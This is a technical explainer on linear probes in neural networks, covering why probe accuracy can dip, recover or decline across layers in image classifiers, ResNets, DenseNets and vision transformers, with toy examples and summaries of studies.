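# Why linear probe accuracy falls and rises across the layers of a neural network

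## What a linear probe measures at each layer

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to find out how well they predict some property of the input, such as a word's part of speech or the kind of animal in a photograph. The network itself stays frozen while the probe is trained. Networks process their input in a sequence of layers, and researchers usually train a separate probe on each one. Plotting the accuracy of these probes against layer number gives a depth curve.

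A linear probe measures how well a linear readout can recover a property at one place in the network (its linear decodability there), which is narrower than whether the information is present. Many depth curves climb, as one might expect when every layer builds on the layers before it. Others peak early and then fall, or fall in the middle of the network and recover, and some rise and fall several times. A fall sometimes means that the network has discarded the property, but it can also mean that the information is still there in a form that a linear readout recovers less well. This distinction matters in practice when someone has to choose which layer to probe in a deployed model to flag certain behaviours.

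### Layers, tokens and the residual stream

A layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results on. These results are the layer's activations. For a given input, the activations at layer $k$ form a vector, $h_k$. In a convolutional image network, they form a grid of short vectors, one for each position in the image. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, the input is a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or square patches of an image), and each layer produces one vector per token.

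Much interpretability work on transformers follows the description in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token starts as an embedding, a vector from a lookup table. Each block of the network then adds something to it, first from an attention layer and then from a small feedforward network. The running sum is called the residual stream. The feedforward network works on each token separately, while attention copies information from one token's stream into another's. Because blocks only add to the stream, whatever a block writes stays there unless a later block cancels it by adding its negative. The paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads cancel earlier output in this way.

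"Layer 20" is slightly ambiguous because a probe can be attached at several places inside a transformer block. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) lists eight. Researchers usually probe the residual stream as it leaves the block, and readers can assume this unless a study says otherwise.

### One probe per layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method in roughly the form that researchers still use. For a property with $D$ possible values, the probe at layer $k$ computes

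$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$$

where $W$ is a matrix with one row per value, $b$ is a vector of $D$ offsets, and softmax turns the $D$ scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p$ for the correct answer. Nothing flows back into the network. The problem is convex, so there are no local minima for the training to get stuck in, and bad luck in optimisation is a poor excuse for a low score. Too little data, or far too many features, can still be a good one.

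Each layer's probe has its own $W$ and $b$. A property can therefore lie along one direction at layer 10 and a completely different one at layer 11 without changing the accuracy, because the layer-11 probe learns the new direction. Leaving aside regularisation and limited data, no invertible linear change between layers affects probe accuracy.

The method has barely changed. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) standardises the activations and trains one multinomial logistic classifier at each depth of the residual stream, where depth 0 is the embedding. When the property is a number, linear regression replaces the classifier, and the curve shows an error or the share of variance explained ($R^2$).

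A probe can score highly on a property even if the network doesn't use it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats probe accuracy as a proxy for how accessible the information is, and distinguishes this from causal use, which can be established only by intervening on the activations.

### The shapes of a depth curve

Four shapes come up again and again:

- A steady rise climbs to the last layers, or levels off before them. In *How Much is Left?* (2026), probes on the language model Qwen3-4B predict how many tokens of its answer are still to come. Their error is high in the early layers, drops mostly through the middle third, and then stays flat at around 80 tokens.
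- A late decline is a fall after the best layer, with no full recovery before the output.
- A dip is a fall followed by a recovery at a later layer.
- A double peak has a dip between two maxima and then falls a second time. A zigzag does this over and over.

The names overlap a little. A double peak contains a dip, and it also ends in a late decline if its second peak is lower. Very small kinks don't need a name because they may be sampling noise. With 1,000 test examples and accuracy near 90%, the standard error of each point on the curve is about one percentage point.

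### Why accuracy can rise when information cannot

Information theory has a precise quantity for how much a layer reveals about a property $Y$. The mutual information $I(Y; h) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid h)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $h$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$, for an ideal guesser with unlimited computing power. The data processing inequality limits what can happen to it along a chain. If each layer depends only on the one before,

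$$Y \to h_1 \to h_2 \to h_3 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(Y; h_3) \le I(Y; h_2) \le I(Y; h_1).$$

Computation can lose information about $Y$ but never add any, so if probe accuracy tracked mutual information, every depth curve would be flat or falling. Alain and Bengio noticed that their own rising curves seemed to contradict this, and concluded that deep networks produce convenient representations, and that convenience is distinct from information content.

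Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, pushed the point further. They showed that a probe gives only a lower bound,

$$I(Y; h) \ge H(Y) - \mathrm{CE},$$

where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the probe's cross-entropy and the gap is the distance (a Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the probe's probabilities and the true ones. So a poor score has two possible causes, a layer with little information or a probe that extracts it badly. They also argued that the language model BERT almost certainly gives every sentence its own set of vectors. The mapping is then reversible, and BERT's vectors contain exactly as much about grammar as the raw sentence does. Their own measurements illustrate how far a probe can fall short. For parts of speech in Basque, probes on BERT ended with *more* remaining uncertainty (0.36 bits) than probes on plain word vectors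 without context (0.29 bits), although in principle one can recover the word, and hence its plain vector, from BERT's output. And these were multi-layer probes, more flexible than linear ones.

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a decoder-only transformer, the type of left-to-right text generator in common use today, two different prompts produce different last-token vectors with probability one, both at random initialisation and after any finite amount of training. They also compared about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found no two prompts with the same vector at any layer, and they reconstructed 20-token prompts without error from GPT-2 Small's hidden states at a single layer. They conclude that when a probe fails, it is not because the information is missing.

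The theorem guarantees only that the two vectors differ, and a difference in the seventh decimal place is enough. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) also reports no exact collisions between states, but finds that the separation between them can shrink considerably with longer contexts and when the model's numbers are stored at very low precision. The proof doesn't extend to image networks, many of which use an activation function (ReLU) that sets every negative number to zero and so can destroy information. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used a linear decoder to try to reconstruct each convolutional layer's input from its output. In seven of their nine networks, the recoverable share of the variance fell from nearly 100% at the first layer to between 10% and 40% at the last, leaving out layers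 with 1×1 filters. This drop doesn't measure exactly how much information the layers destroy, because a better decoder would recover more.

### Usable information

What a probe does measure has a definition of its own. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from a limited guesser, who may only use predictors from some family $\mathcal{V}$. The uncertainty that remains after seeing $h$ is the best cross-entropy any member of the family can reach,

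$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[h](Y)\right],$$

and the usable information is the improvement over guessing without $h$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(h \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid h).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, $\mathcal{V}$-information is ordinary mutual information. A linear probe estimates the version in which $\mathcal{V}$ contains only the maps $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$. For linear regression with a fixed Gaussian error, $\mathcal{V}$-information equals $R^2$ times the variance of the target. It is much easier to estimate than mutual information. For simple families, the estimation error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, whereas estimates of mutual information are unreliable in high dimensions.

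Usable information does not obey the data processing inequality, so computation can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. The ciphertext and the plain text contain the same information about the sender's plans, but a reader who cannot break the cipher learns a great deal from the plain text and almost nothing from the ciphertext. Decryption therefore creates usable information. The layers of a network can also increase usable information, or decrease it.

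Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, applied the definition to depth curves, measured in bits. In the language model RoBERTa, linear probes find less information about parts of speech in the later layers. Hewitt and colleagues then gave every probe the word's original embedding as well, so that a layer only had to supply what the embedding lacked. This contextual information lasted much deeper into the network, so the late decline partly reflects the loss of information available from the word itself.

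### Two bits and a dip

A toy example shows that probe accuracy can dip sharply and recover without any loss of information. Take two independent bits, $a$ and $b$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Layer 1 holds the pair $(a, b)$, layer 2 holds $(ab, b)$, and layer 3 holds $(a, b)$ again. Each step multiplies the first number by the second, and the second step recovers $a$ because $ab \cdot b = a$. A network needs only two ReLU units to compute this product, since $ab = |a + b| - 1$ for these values.

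We probe for $a$. At layers 1 and 3, $a$ is the first coordinate, so a linear probe predicts it perfectly. At layer 2, the cases with $a = +1$ are at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and the cases with $a = -1$ are at $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. Each pair occupies opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates the two pairs. A linear score $w_1 u + w_2 v + c$ that separated them would have to be positive at the first two points and negative at the other two. Adding the scores within each pair cancels the weights, so the first pair requires $c > 0$ and the second requires $c < 0$.

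Logistic regression does even worse than the best line. At $w_1 = w_2 = c = 0$, the gradient of the cross-entropy depends only on the averages of $a$, $b$ and $ab$, which are all zero. Since the problem is convex, that point is the optimum. The trained probe therefore gives both answers a probability of one half for every input, and its cross-entropy is one bit.

| | Layer 1: $(a, b)$ | Layer 2: $(ab, b)$ | Layer 3: $(a, b)$ |
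|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with $a$ | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Usable information for a linear probe | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Accuracy of logistic regression | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the best straight line | 100% | 75% | 100% |

The best line classifies three of the four points correctly, for instance by predicting $+1$ only at $(1, 1)$. So the depth of a dip in accuracy depends partly on how one fits the probe. It can also depend on the sample. If the four cases are not quite equally common in the training data, the fitted line tilts slightly, and accuracy can be far from 50% even though the cross-entropy stays close to one bit.

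A probe for the product $ab$ would show the opposite pattern, with accuracy starting at chance, rising to perfect, and falling back to chance, because the same step of computation that hides one property from linear probes exposes the other.

How would an experimenter who saw only the three accuracies for $a$ know that layer 2 had kept it? From the recovery. Layer 3 computes its values from layer 2 and nothing else, so the data processing inequality and the lower bound from Pimentel and colleagues combine into

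$$I(a; h_2) \ge I(a; h_3) \ge H(a) - \mathrm{CE}_3 = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

If a linear probe is accurate at a late layer, every earlier layer must contain at least as much information about the probed property as that probe recovers. A dip differs from a late decline mainly because accuracy recovers at a later layer, which shows that the recovered information was present throughout the dip. After a late decline, there is no later recovery to show this, so the information may have been lost or may just be in a form that no linear probe can read.

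The example leaves out the transformer's residual stream, to which each block adds its output. If the stream has unused dimensions, a block could write $ab$ into them and leave $a$ unchanged, so the probe would still find $a$. To produce the dip, the block has to replace $a$ with $ab$ by adding $ab - a$ to $a$.

### Three gaps in the chain

The argument from recovery assumes that $h_3$ depends only on $h_2$, which is true when $h_2$ is the complete state of the network at that depth. In practice, probes usually read only part of that state, and there are three common ways they miss the rest.

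Attention can restore information to a token's vector by copying it from another token. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, trained linear probes on every layer of Llama-2-7b to identify the current token and its neighbours. On the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", accuracy for both the current and the preceding tokens collapses within the early layers, but on other tokens it does not. The vector at "Star" still identifies "Star", so a later layer could copy that information to "Wars" again, and probe accuracy there would recover even though the vector at "Wars" had stopped carrying it in a usable form. (By the injectivity theorem, the vector at "Wars" always determines the whole text up to that point, but a trace in the last decimal places has little practical use.) In a left-to-right model, information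 only moves forward, so the second copy has to be at an earlier token. In models that attend in both directions, including most image transformers, information can move to another token and back.

Image transformers move a lot of information between tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that the image model DINOv2 uses a small share of its patches, mostly plain background, to store information about the whole image. A linear probe on one of these patches identifies its position correctly 22.8% of the time, against 41.7% for an ordinary patch. These patches do better than ordinary ones when the probe predicts the class of the image, with 69.0% against 65.8% on the standard ImageNet set and 79.1% against 17.1% on aircraft types. The original study had linked these outlier patches to model size, but *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*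 (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) tested more models and also found them in several smaller ones. Probe accuracy on a single token can therefore fall with depth because the information has moved to another token. The same concern applies to language models probed only at the last token. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) acknowledges that probing this token at two fixed layers can miss information in the preceding text that predicts the outcome.

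Pooling discards some of a layer's information before the probe receives it. A transformer layer has one vector per token, and researchers commonly average these vectors when probing for a property of the whole input. If two tokens hold $+a$ and $-a$, their average is zero whatever $a$ is, so the probe cannot recover $a$. If the next layer flips the sign of one of them, the average becomes $a$ or $-a$ and the probe succeeds. This does not violate the inequality, because the next layer worked from the separate vectors, not their average. Large layers in image networks can require cruder reductions. Some early layers of the Inception v3 network have hundreds of thousands of activations, so Alain and Bengio gave each probe a random 1,000 of them. They acknowledged that this favours layers that had fewer activations to begin with.

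In a network with skip connections, a probe can miss information that the network still carries. A residual block computes $x + r(x)$, and a probe on the branch output $r(x)$ receives only what the block contributes. If the block adds nothing about a property, the probe scores badly even though $x$ still contains that information. Of the eight probe locations that Odonnat and colleagues list, four lie inside such branches (the attention output and three steps of the feedforward part), and the others are the residual stream itself or a normalised copy of it. Probes on branches can also be more accurate. Across 270 combinations of image model and dataset, the feedforward activations gave the most accurate probe in 64.8% of cases and the block's output in only 5.9%. Accuracy will therefore probably zigzag in a plot that mixes the two kinds of location.

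Given these gaps, a recovery in probe accuracy supports a slightly weaker conclusion than in the toy example: the information was still somewhere in the network at the depth where accuracy fell. It may have been at another token, in a detail that pooling removed, or on a skip connection.

### Four explanations for a fall

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for falls in real depth curves. The first is recoding, in which the network keeps the property but represents it in a form that suits a linear probe less well, as with $a$ at layer 2. The second is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and other features interfere with reading any one of them. The third is that the probe is limited by its linear form, its training data, or the token and pooling that its user chose. The fourth comes from information bottleneck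 theory, in which a network discards information about its input while keeping what its training task requires, so a property the task doesn't require is actually lost.

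## Image classifiers: a nearly steady rise, with drops at bypassed layers

The expectation that probe accuracy rises with depth comes from image classifiers. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 and tried them on three convolutional networks. The probes predicted the same classes the networks were trained on, and their accuracy rose with depth almost without exception. Later work has mostly confirmed this for networks probed on their own training classes. Many of the exceptions depend on where in a block, or on which token, the probe is placed.

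### The original curves

ResNet-50 sorts photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. Alain and Bengio put a probe on the sum at the end of each of its 16 residual blocks. Probe error fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the last. It rose only once, from 0.76 to 0.77 at the eighth block, where the grid of image positions (the feature map) shrinks from 28 by 28 to 14 by 14 and the number of channels, or values per position, doubles from 512 to 1,024. Because the error figures are rounded to two decimals, the true increase could be anything from almost nothing to two percentage points. Shrinking the map doesn't always raise the error, which fell from 0.51 to 0.41 when the map shrank again, from 14 by 14 to 7 by 7.

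Each of these probes received one number per channel, the average over all positions. This could favour late layers, since the first block has 256 channels and the last has 2,048. If the input image was averaged the same way, its probe received only three numbers, the mean red, green and blue. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, tested for this effect in their own ResNets. They cut the early feature maps into patches and joined the values in each patch into one list, so that early layers supplied about as many numbers as late ones. Accuracy improved only very slightly, so the number of channels probably explains little of the rise.

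The comparison is rougher for Inception v3 because each probe used a random 1,000 activations, which were a quarter of the total at some locations but only about 0.2% of the 426,320 at the largest. But 13 of the 17 locations have more than 100,000 activations, and the error still fell almost steadily.

The third network was a small one for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Alain and Bengio probed it before and after every convolution, activation function and pooling step. Before training, the random layers already reduced probe error from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first ReLU, so probe accuracy can rise across layers without the network having learned anything. After training, the error fell at every step except the first fully connected layer, where it rose slightly before the activation function. This is unsurprising because a fully connected layer without its activation function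 is a linear map, so a linear probe on its output is also a linear probe on its input. With unlimited data, the step cannot help a probe and may hurt it. Convolutions are linear too, but the error fell across them, presumably because probes with limited data benefit from better-arranged features.

### Why training favours a rise without guaranteeing one

A classifier's final step is a linear classifier, and training minimises the cross-entropy of its predictions. This strongly pushes the last hidden layer to make the classes linearly separable. The loss has no term for separability at earlier layers, where Alain and Bengio describe it as a by-product and found its regularity surprising.

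Accuracy is still likely to rise with depth because a single layer can change the representation only a little, so it takes many layers to get from pixels to separable classes. In a residual network, for example, each block only adds a correction to a running sum. The second-to-last layer's representation will usually resemble the last layer's, so the classes should be nearly as separable there.

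But the loss doesn't rule out a dip. Suppose we insert two steps in the middle of a trained classifier, one that scrambles a feature (as when $ab$ replaced $a$ in the two-bit example) and one that restores it. The predictions and the loss don't change, but a probe for that feature fails between the two steps. Gradient descent may rarely find such solutions in practice, but no theorem rules them out.

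In 2026, Odonnat and colleagues tested the role of the training task more directly by probing every layer of a pretrained image model on a new dataset, before and after fine-tuning the model on that dataset. When the new images differed a lot from the pretraining data, accuracy peaked at intermediate layers before fine-tuning but rose all the way to the final layers afterward. This is good evidence that the steady rise comes from matching the probe's task to the network's, not from depth alone.

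### A network with an unused half

Alain and Bengio also built a network with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each to classify MNIST digits. A network this deep normally fails to train, but this one trained once they added a single skip connection that carried the input past the first half. They expected the second half to become useful first, and wanted to know whether the first half would later become useful too.

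After 2,000 minibatches, the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the first half of the network, although its weights were not zero. The training loss did not reveal this, because the second half could solve the task using the input from the skip connection. In such a network, probe accuracy is low throughout the bypassed layers and recovers immediately where the skip connection rejoins. This recovery doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because the skip connection carries the input around the bypassed layers, so their activations were never the network's complete state.

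### Zigzags in residual and dense networks

The same effect appears on a smaller scale in standard networks. In *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2021) trained several architectures on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and probed the output of every convolutional layer. In the later part of ResNet34, accuracy fell from the first convolution of each residual block to the second, then rose again at the first convolution of the next block. Richter and colleagues concluded that the network was skipping most of these blocks.

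To see how skipping produces a zigzag, we can follow the class information through one such block:

1. The block receives the running sum $x$, from which a probe can already predict the class well.
2. The first convolution reads $x$. Its output can still contain the class information in $x$, so a probe does well here too.
3. The second convolution produces the branch output $r(x)$. In a skipped block it contains little information about the class, so a probe does badly.
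4. The block adds $r(x)$ to $x$. As long as $r(x)$ doesn't interfere much, a probe on the sum does as well as it did on $x$. The first convolution of the next block reads this sum, so accuracy recovers there.

A plot of convolution outputs alternates between steps 2 and 3, while a plot of the sums contains only step 4 and stays level. The ResNet-50 curve looks so smooth partly because Alain and Bengio probed the sums.

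However, low accuracy on a branch doesn't prove that the block is idle. Suppose the class is $c = \pm 1$ and an unrelated quantity $n$ is $-2$, $0$ or $2$, all equally likely. An idle block receives $(c, n)$ and adds nothing. A useful block receives $(c + \lvert n \rvert, n)$ and subtracts $\lvert n \rvert$, which two ReLU units can compute. The table gives the accuracy of the best linear probe for $c$.

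| Probe location | Idle block | Useful block |
|---|---|---|
| Sum entering the block | $(c, n)$: 100% | $(c + \lvert n \rvert, n)$: 83% |
| Branch output | $(0, 0)$: 50% | $(-\lvert n \rvert, 0)$: 50% |
| Sum leaving the block | $(c, n)$: 100% | $(c, n)$: 100% |

Probe accuracy is at chance on both branches because neither output depends on $c$, but one of the blocks has removed interference that was lowering accuracy on the sum by 17 points. Only probing the sums before and after the block distinguishes the two cases.

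So the claim that ResNet34 skips its late blocks needs other evidence, and there is a fair amount of it. It concerns the receptive field, which is the square of input pixels that can influence one position in a layer's output. In a network without skip connections, its width $f_l$ at layer $l$ grows according to

$$f_l = f_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i<l} g_i,$$

where $k_l$ is the width of the layer's filter and $g_i$ is the stride, the step by which the filter at layer $i$ moves. Once the receptive field covers the whole image, another layer has no new surroundings to take in. Richter, Schöning and colleagues (2021), in *Should You Go Deeper?*, call the first layer whose input has a receptive field larger than the image the border layer. In VGG networks, which have no skip connections, probe accuracy rose up to the border layer and then stayed flat. In ResNet18 and ResNet34, with the border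 computed along the path with the smallest receptive field, the sudden drops occurred only after it.

Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021), in *Size Matters*, changed the sizes involved and watched the curves change:

- Placing the small CIFAR-10 images on a black canvas of 160 by 160 pixels left the unproductive tail in place, while enlarging the images to fill the canvas spread the improvement over many more layers. What matters is therefore the size of the object and not the number of pixels.
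- Removing the skip connections from ResNet18 gave it the flat tail of a VGG network. The drops seem to require both surplus layers and a way around them.
- Reducing the early downsampling shrank the receptive field of ResNet18 from 413 to 109 pixels. Probe accuracy then climbed steadily through the whole network, and test accuracy went from 84.61% to 91.95%. ResNet34 improved in the same way, from 82.76% to 92.21%.

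In *Should You Go Deeper?*, Richter and colleagues also replaced everything from the border layer onwards with a simple classifier and retrained the network. Average test accuracy over ten runs improved for every architecture they tried. This shows that a retrained network can do without those layers, but doesn't strictly show that the original network ignored them. Together with the changes in receptive field, though, it makes a convincing case that the original did.

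DenseNets use a different kind of bypass, in which each layer in a dense block receives the concatenated outputs of all earlier layers in the block. Information can therefore skip any number of layers. In an 18-layer DenseNet, Richter and colleagues found that probe accuracy decayed across the entire last block instead of alternating, even though the network's own predictions remained much better than the probes'. The final classifier reads all the collected outputs, including the good ones from before the decay, whereas each probe reads only one layer's output.

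### First token or average in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, the choice of token can matter as much as the choice of layer. The standard design adds a classification token to the image patches and reads the prediction from it, while an alternative omits this token and averages all the patches at the end. Raghu and colleagues trained both versions of a small model, ViT-B/32, and probed each layer with only ten labelled ImageNet images per class.

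The two curves were very similar when each version was probed with the readout it was trained to use, but not when it was probed with the other's. In the averaging model, probes on the first token did very badly in the early layers but almost matched probes on the average by the last layer. The first token in this model is just a patch from one corner of the image, so training puts little pressure on early layers to store the whole image's class there. By the last layer, attention has spread the class information so widely that a probe can read it from almost any token. In the classification-token model, averaging the tokens worked as well as reading the classification token until the last several layers, where the averaged curve levelled off.

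Raghu and colleagues also probed the image tokens of the classification-token model one at a time, and accuracy was poor even in late layers. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, suggest that image tokens may still carry class information. They multiplied each token's vector by the matrix the model uses to score classes, rather than training a probe. In the last block of their ViT-B/32, the correct class ranked first for 60.73% of image tokens. The average ranking of the correct class improved over the blocks in all seven variants they tested, including one trained with averaging. The two studies used differently trained models, so their results aren't directly comparable, but the probes may have done poorly because ten examples per class were too few to find the right directions.

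They also confirmed that the class information in a patch comes largely from other patches. When they blocked attention between image tokens, the 60.73% figure dropped to 0.12%. Blocking attention from the image tokens to the classification token made no difference.

### Two peaks in a retinal network

Blumer, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Using a Cross-Task Grid of Linear Probes to Interpret CNN Model Predictions*, trained 93 copies of Inception v3 on photographs of the retina, each to predict a different variable, such as age, blood pressure or whether the image showed a left or right eye. They then trained linear probes on 19 layers of each copy to predict all 93 variables, about 164,000 probes in total. When a probe predicted the variable its network had been trained on, accuracy levelled off or kept rising in the final layers. For other variables, accuracy usually peaked in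 the middle layers. The researchers could not explain this pattern.

Blumer and colleagues then counted how often each layer was the best one, leaving out the same-variable cases. The counts had two peaks, around layers 6–7 and layers 11–12. This doesn't imply that any single depth curve has two maxima. Two groups of variables whose curves each peak once, but at different depths, would produce the same histogram. So would a tiny dip around layers 8 to 10 shared by all the curves, because the counts don't reflect how much better the best layer is. The 93 networks all started from the same ImageNet weights, so a quirk of those weights could easily show up thousands of times.

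Blumer and colleagues considered whether the changing number of channels caused the peaks, but the peaks didn't obviously coincide with those changes. They also suggested that correlations between the variables might be responsible. Plotting the margin between the best layer and its neighbours would be an easy way to start.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent measurements mostly agree with the 2016 result. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) probed ResNet152 on 300 ImageNet classes, and accuracy peaked only at the end of the network. Accuracy on the much coarser distinction between animals and objects levelled off around layer 124. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports that accuracy improves towards the top of ResNet-18 and the transformer ViT-B/16, both for specific classes and for the broader categories that contain them.

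Probing the block's summed output avoids the zigzag in accuracy between branch and sum. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) describes this output as the standard choice for vision transformers. Odonnat and colleagues often found that probes on the feedforward activations were more accurate, but this may be partly because those activations usually have more dimensions than the sum.

The main challenge to the idea of a smooth rise comes from *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations* (Mahaut and Baroni, 2026), which used a separate yes-or-no probe for each ImageNet class. The accuracy curves for single classes were fairly smooth in transformers, but many were uneven in ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. In the most extreme example, the probe for pizza reached 100% accuracy early, fell to 50% for a few layers, and then kept jumping back up. The layer with the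 highest accuracy also varied by class.

The pizza curve may be noisy because its score depends on about five photographs of pizza. Mahaut and Baroni trained the probes on ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images per class, and held out a tenth for testing. But sampling noise should affect the transformers just as much, and ConvNeXt was also rougher in a separate test with 10,000 images, which compared each image's nearest neighbours from layer to layer.

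Mahaut and Baroni suggest that the jumps may occur because convolutions combine only neighbouring positions. Their own comparisons are evidence against this as a full explanation, because two ConvNeXt models with different training methods changed much more smoothly from layer to layer. ConvNeXt also has skip connections, so probing its branches and sums separately would show whether some of the jumps are the same zigzag seen in ResNet34. If jumps remain after that separation, a smooth curve for 1,000 classes together, like the one for ResNet-50, could be hiding large dips for individual classes at different layers.

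## Image models probed on classes they were not trained on

In image classifiers, probe accuracy rises almost steadily across the layers when the probe tests for the classes the network was trained on. On other classes, accuracy often peaks well before the output and then declines, as it did when researchers probed the retinal networks for variables they weren't trained on. Out-of-distribution data differ from the training data, either because the classes are new or only because the style of the images is. The usual explanation for the late decline is that late layers discard information the training task doesn't require. The evidence for this is fairly good in small classifiers and weaker in large pretrained models.

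### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained several networks on CIFAR-10. They fitted one set of probes to predict the ten training classes and another to predict ten classes from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes. Accuracy on the training classes rose quickly, then stayed almost level up to the output. Accuracy on the new classes fell over the layers where training-class accuracy was level, and in most experiments it peaked just before them.

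They call the early layers the extractor and the later layers, where probe accuracy levels off, the tunnel. They define the tunnel as starting at the layer where probe accuracy on the training classes reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. They also give results for a stricter 98% threshold.

| Network | Training data | Start at 95% | Start at 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
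| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| VGG-19 | CIFAR-100 | layer 8 | layer 8 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | layer 20 | layer 29 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-100 | layer 29 | layer 30 |

The threshold hardly matters for VGG-19, but for ResNet34 on CIFAR-10 it moves the start by nine layers.

The tunnel in VGG-19 resembles the unproductive tail that Richter and colleagues explained by receptive fields. Their formula, applied to the standard VGG-19 layout, gives a receptive field of 32 pixels at layer 6 and 40 pixels at layer 7. The tunnel starts at layer 7, the first layer whose receptive field is larger than the 32-pixel image. Receptive fields can't be the whole explanation, because a fully connected network takes in the entire image at its first layer and still develops a tunnel, which started at layer 4 however many layers Masarczyk and colleagues added. The number of classes also matters. When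 they trained ResNet34 on three of the ten classes in another dataset, CINIC-10, the tunnel started at layer 9 instead of layer 17.

The tunnel layers can affect the network's output even when probe accuracy stays level across them. Their weights change little during training, but resetting them to their initial values made VGG-19 much less accurate. Probe accuracy can stay level despite this because each probe is trained on the output of its own layer, whereas the network's final classifier depends on receiving its input in the form it had during training.

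### What makes the tunnel longer or shorter

In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested how general the effect is, using 64 networks and 8,604 probes. They trained most of the networks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and probed each on eight other datasets, including ones of flowers, birds and aircraft.

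They object to defining the tunnel by accuracy on the training classes. In a 17-layer VGG network trained on 32-by-32-pixel images, average accuracy on the new datasets fell from layer 9 onward, while accuracy on the training classes reached 95% of its final value only at layer 14. The original definition would put the start of this tunnel five layers too late. The gap is also evidence against a clean split between layers that build features and layers that compress them, because between layers 9 and 14 the training classes were still becoming easier to separate while the new ones were becoming harder.

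Harun and colleagues instead measure how much of the best accuracy on a new dataset survives to the last layer before the classifier:

$$r = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy at the last layer before the classifier}}{\text{accuracy at the best layer}}$$

Averaged over the eight datasets, $r$ was below 80% in 39 of the 64 networks and at least 95% in only four. Paired comparisons then measured the effect of changing one thing at a time.

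| Change | $r$ before | $r$ after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random crops and flips to the training images | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Remove max pooling from the first two of five stages | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| Shorten the VGG network from 17 layers to 11 | 69.4% | 89.2% |

Max pooling shrinks the feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small square. In an 11-layer VGG network, removing it from the first two stages eliminated the tunnel for all eight datasets. This change slows the growth of the receptive field, as reduced downsampling did in ResNet18.

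More training classes also weakened the tunnel considerably, even when the total number of images stayed at 10,000. More images per class made little difference. Higher resolution helped somewhat. With 224-pixel images, the decline in the 17-layer VGG network began at layer 13 instead of layer 9. But across all the paired tests, resolution had a small effect on $r$, and 64-pixel images were no better than 32-pixel ones.

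Harun and colleagues also probed eight widely used models pretrained on the full ImageNet set of 1,000 classes. Only the two ResNet-50 models had a tunnel, and it was weak. They therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that more diverse training data makes the tunnel start later and that enough diversity prevents it. Much of the original effect seems to come from training on small images with few classes.

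### Vision transformers: which layer and which part of it

Probe accuracy can still fall in the deep layers of a pretrained transformer. Odonnat and colleagues studied this problem in two papers in 2026. The first, *Layer by layer, module by module* (March), probed the classification token of an 86-million-parameter vision transformer on 11 datasets. The model had been pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million images in about 21,000 classes. Before fine-tuning, probe accuracy in its deep layers was high on photographs of flowers but fell on less familiar images, such as CIFAR-10 photographs with added noise.

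They concluded that the main cause was distribution shift, the difference between the pretraining data and the new data. An earlier explanation was autoregressive training, in which a model predicts its input piece by piece. But the vision experiments supporting that explanation used only ImageNet, which the models had seen in pretraining.

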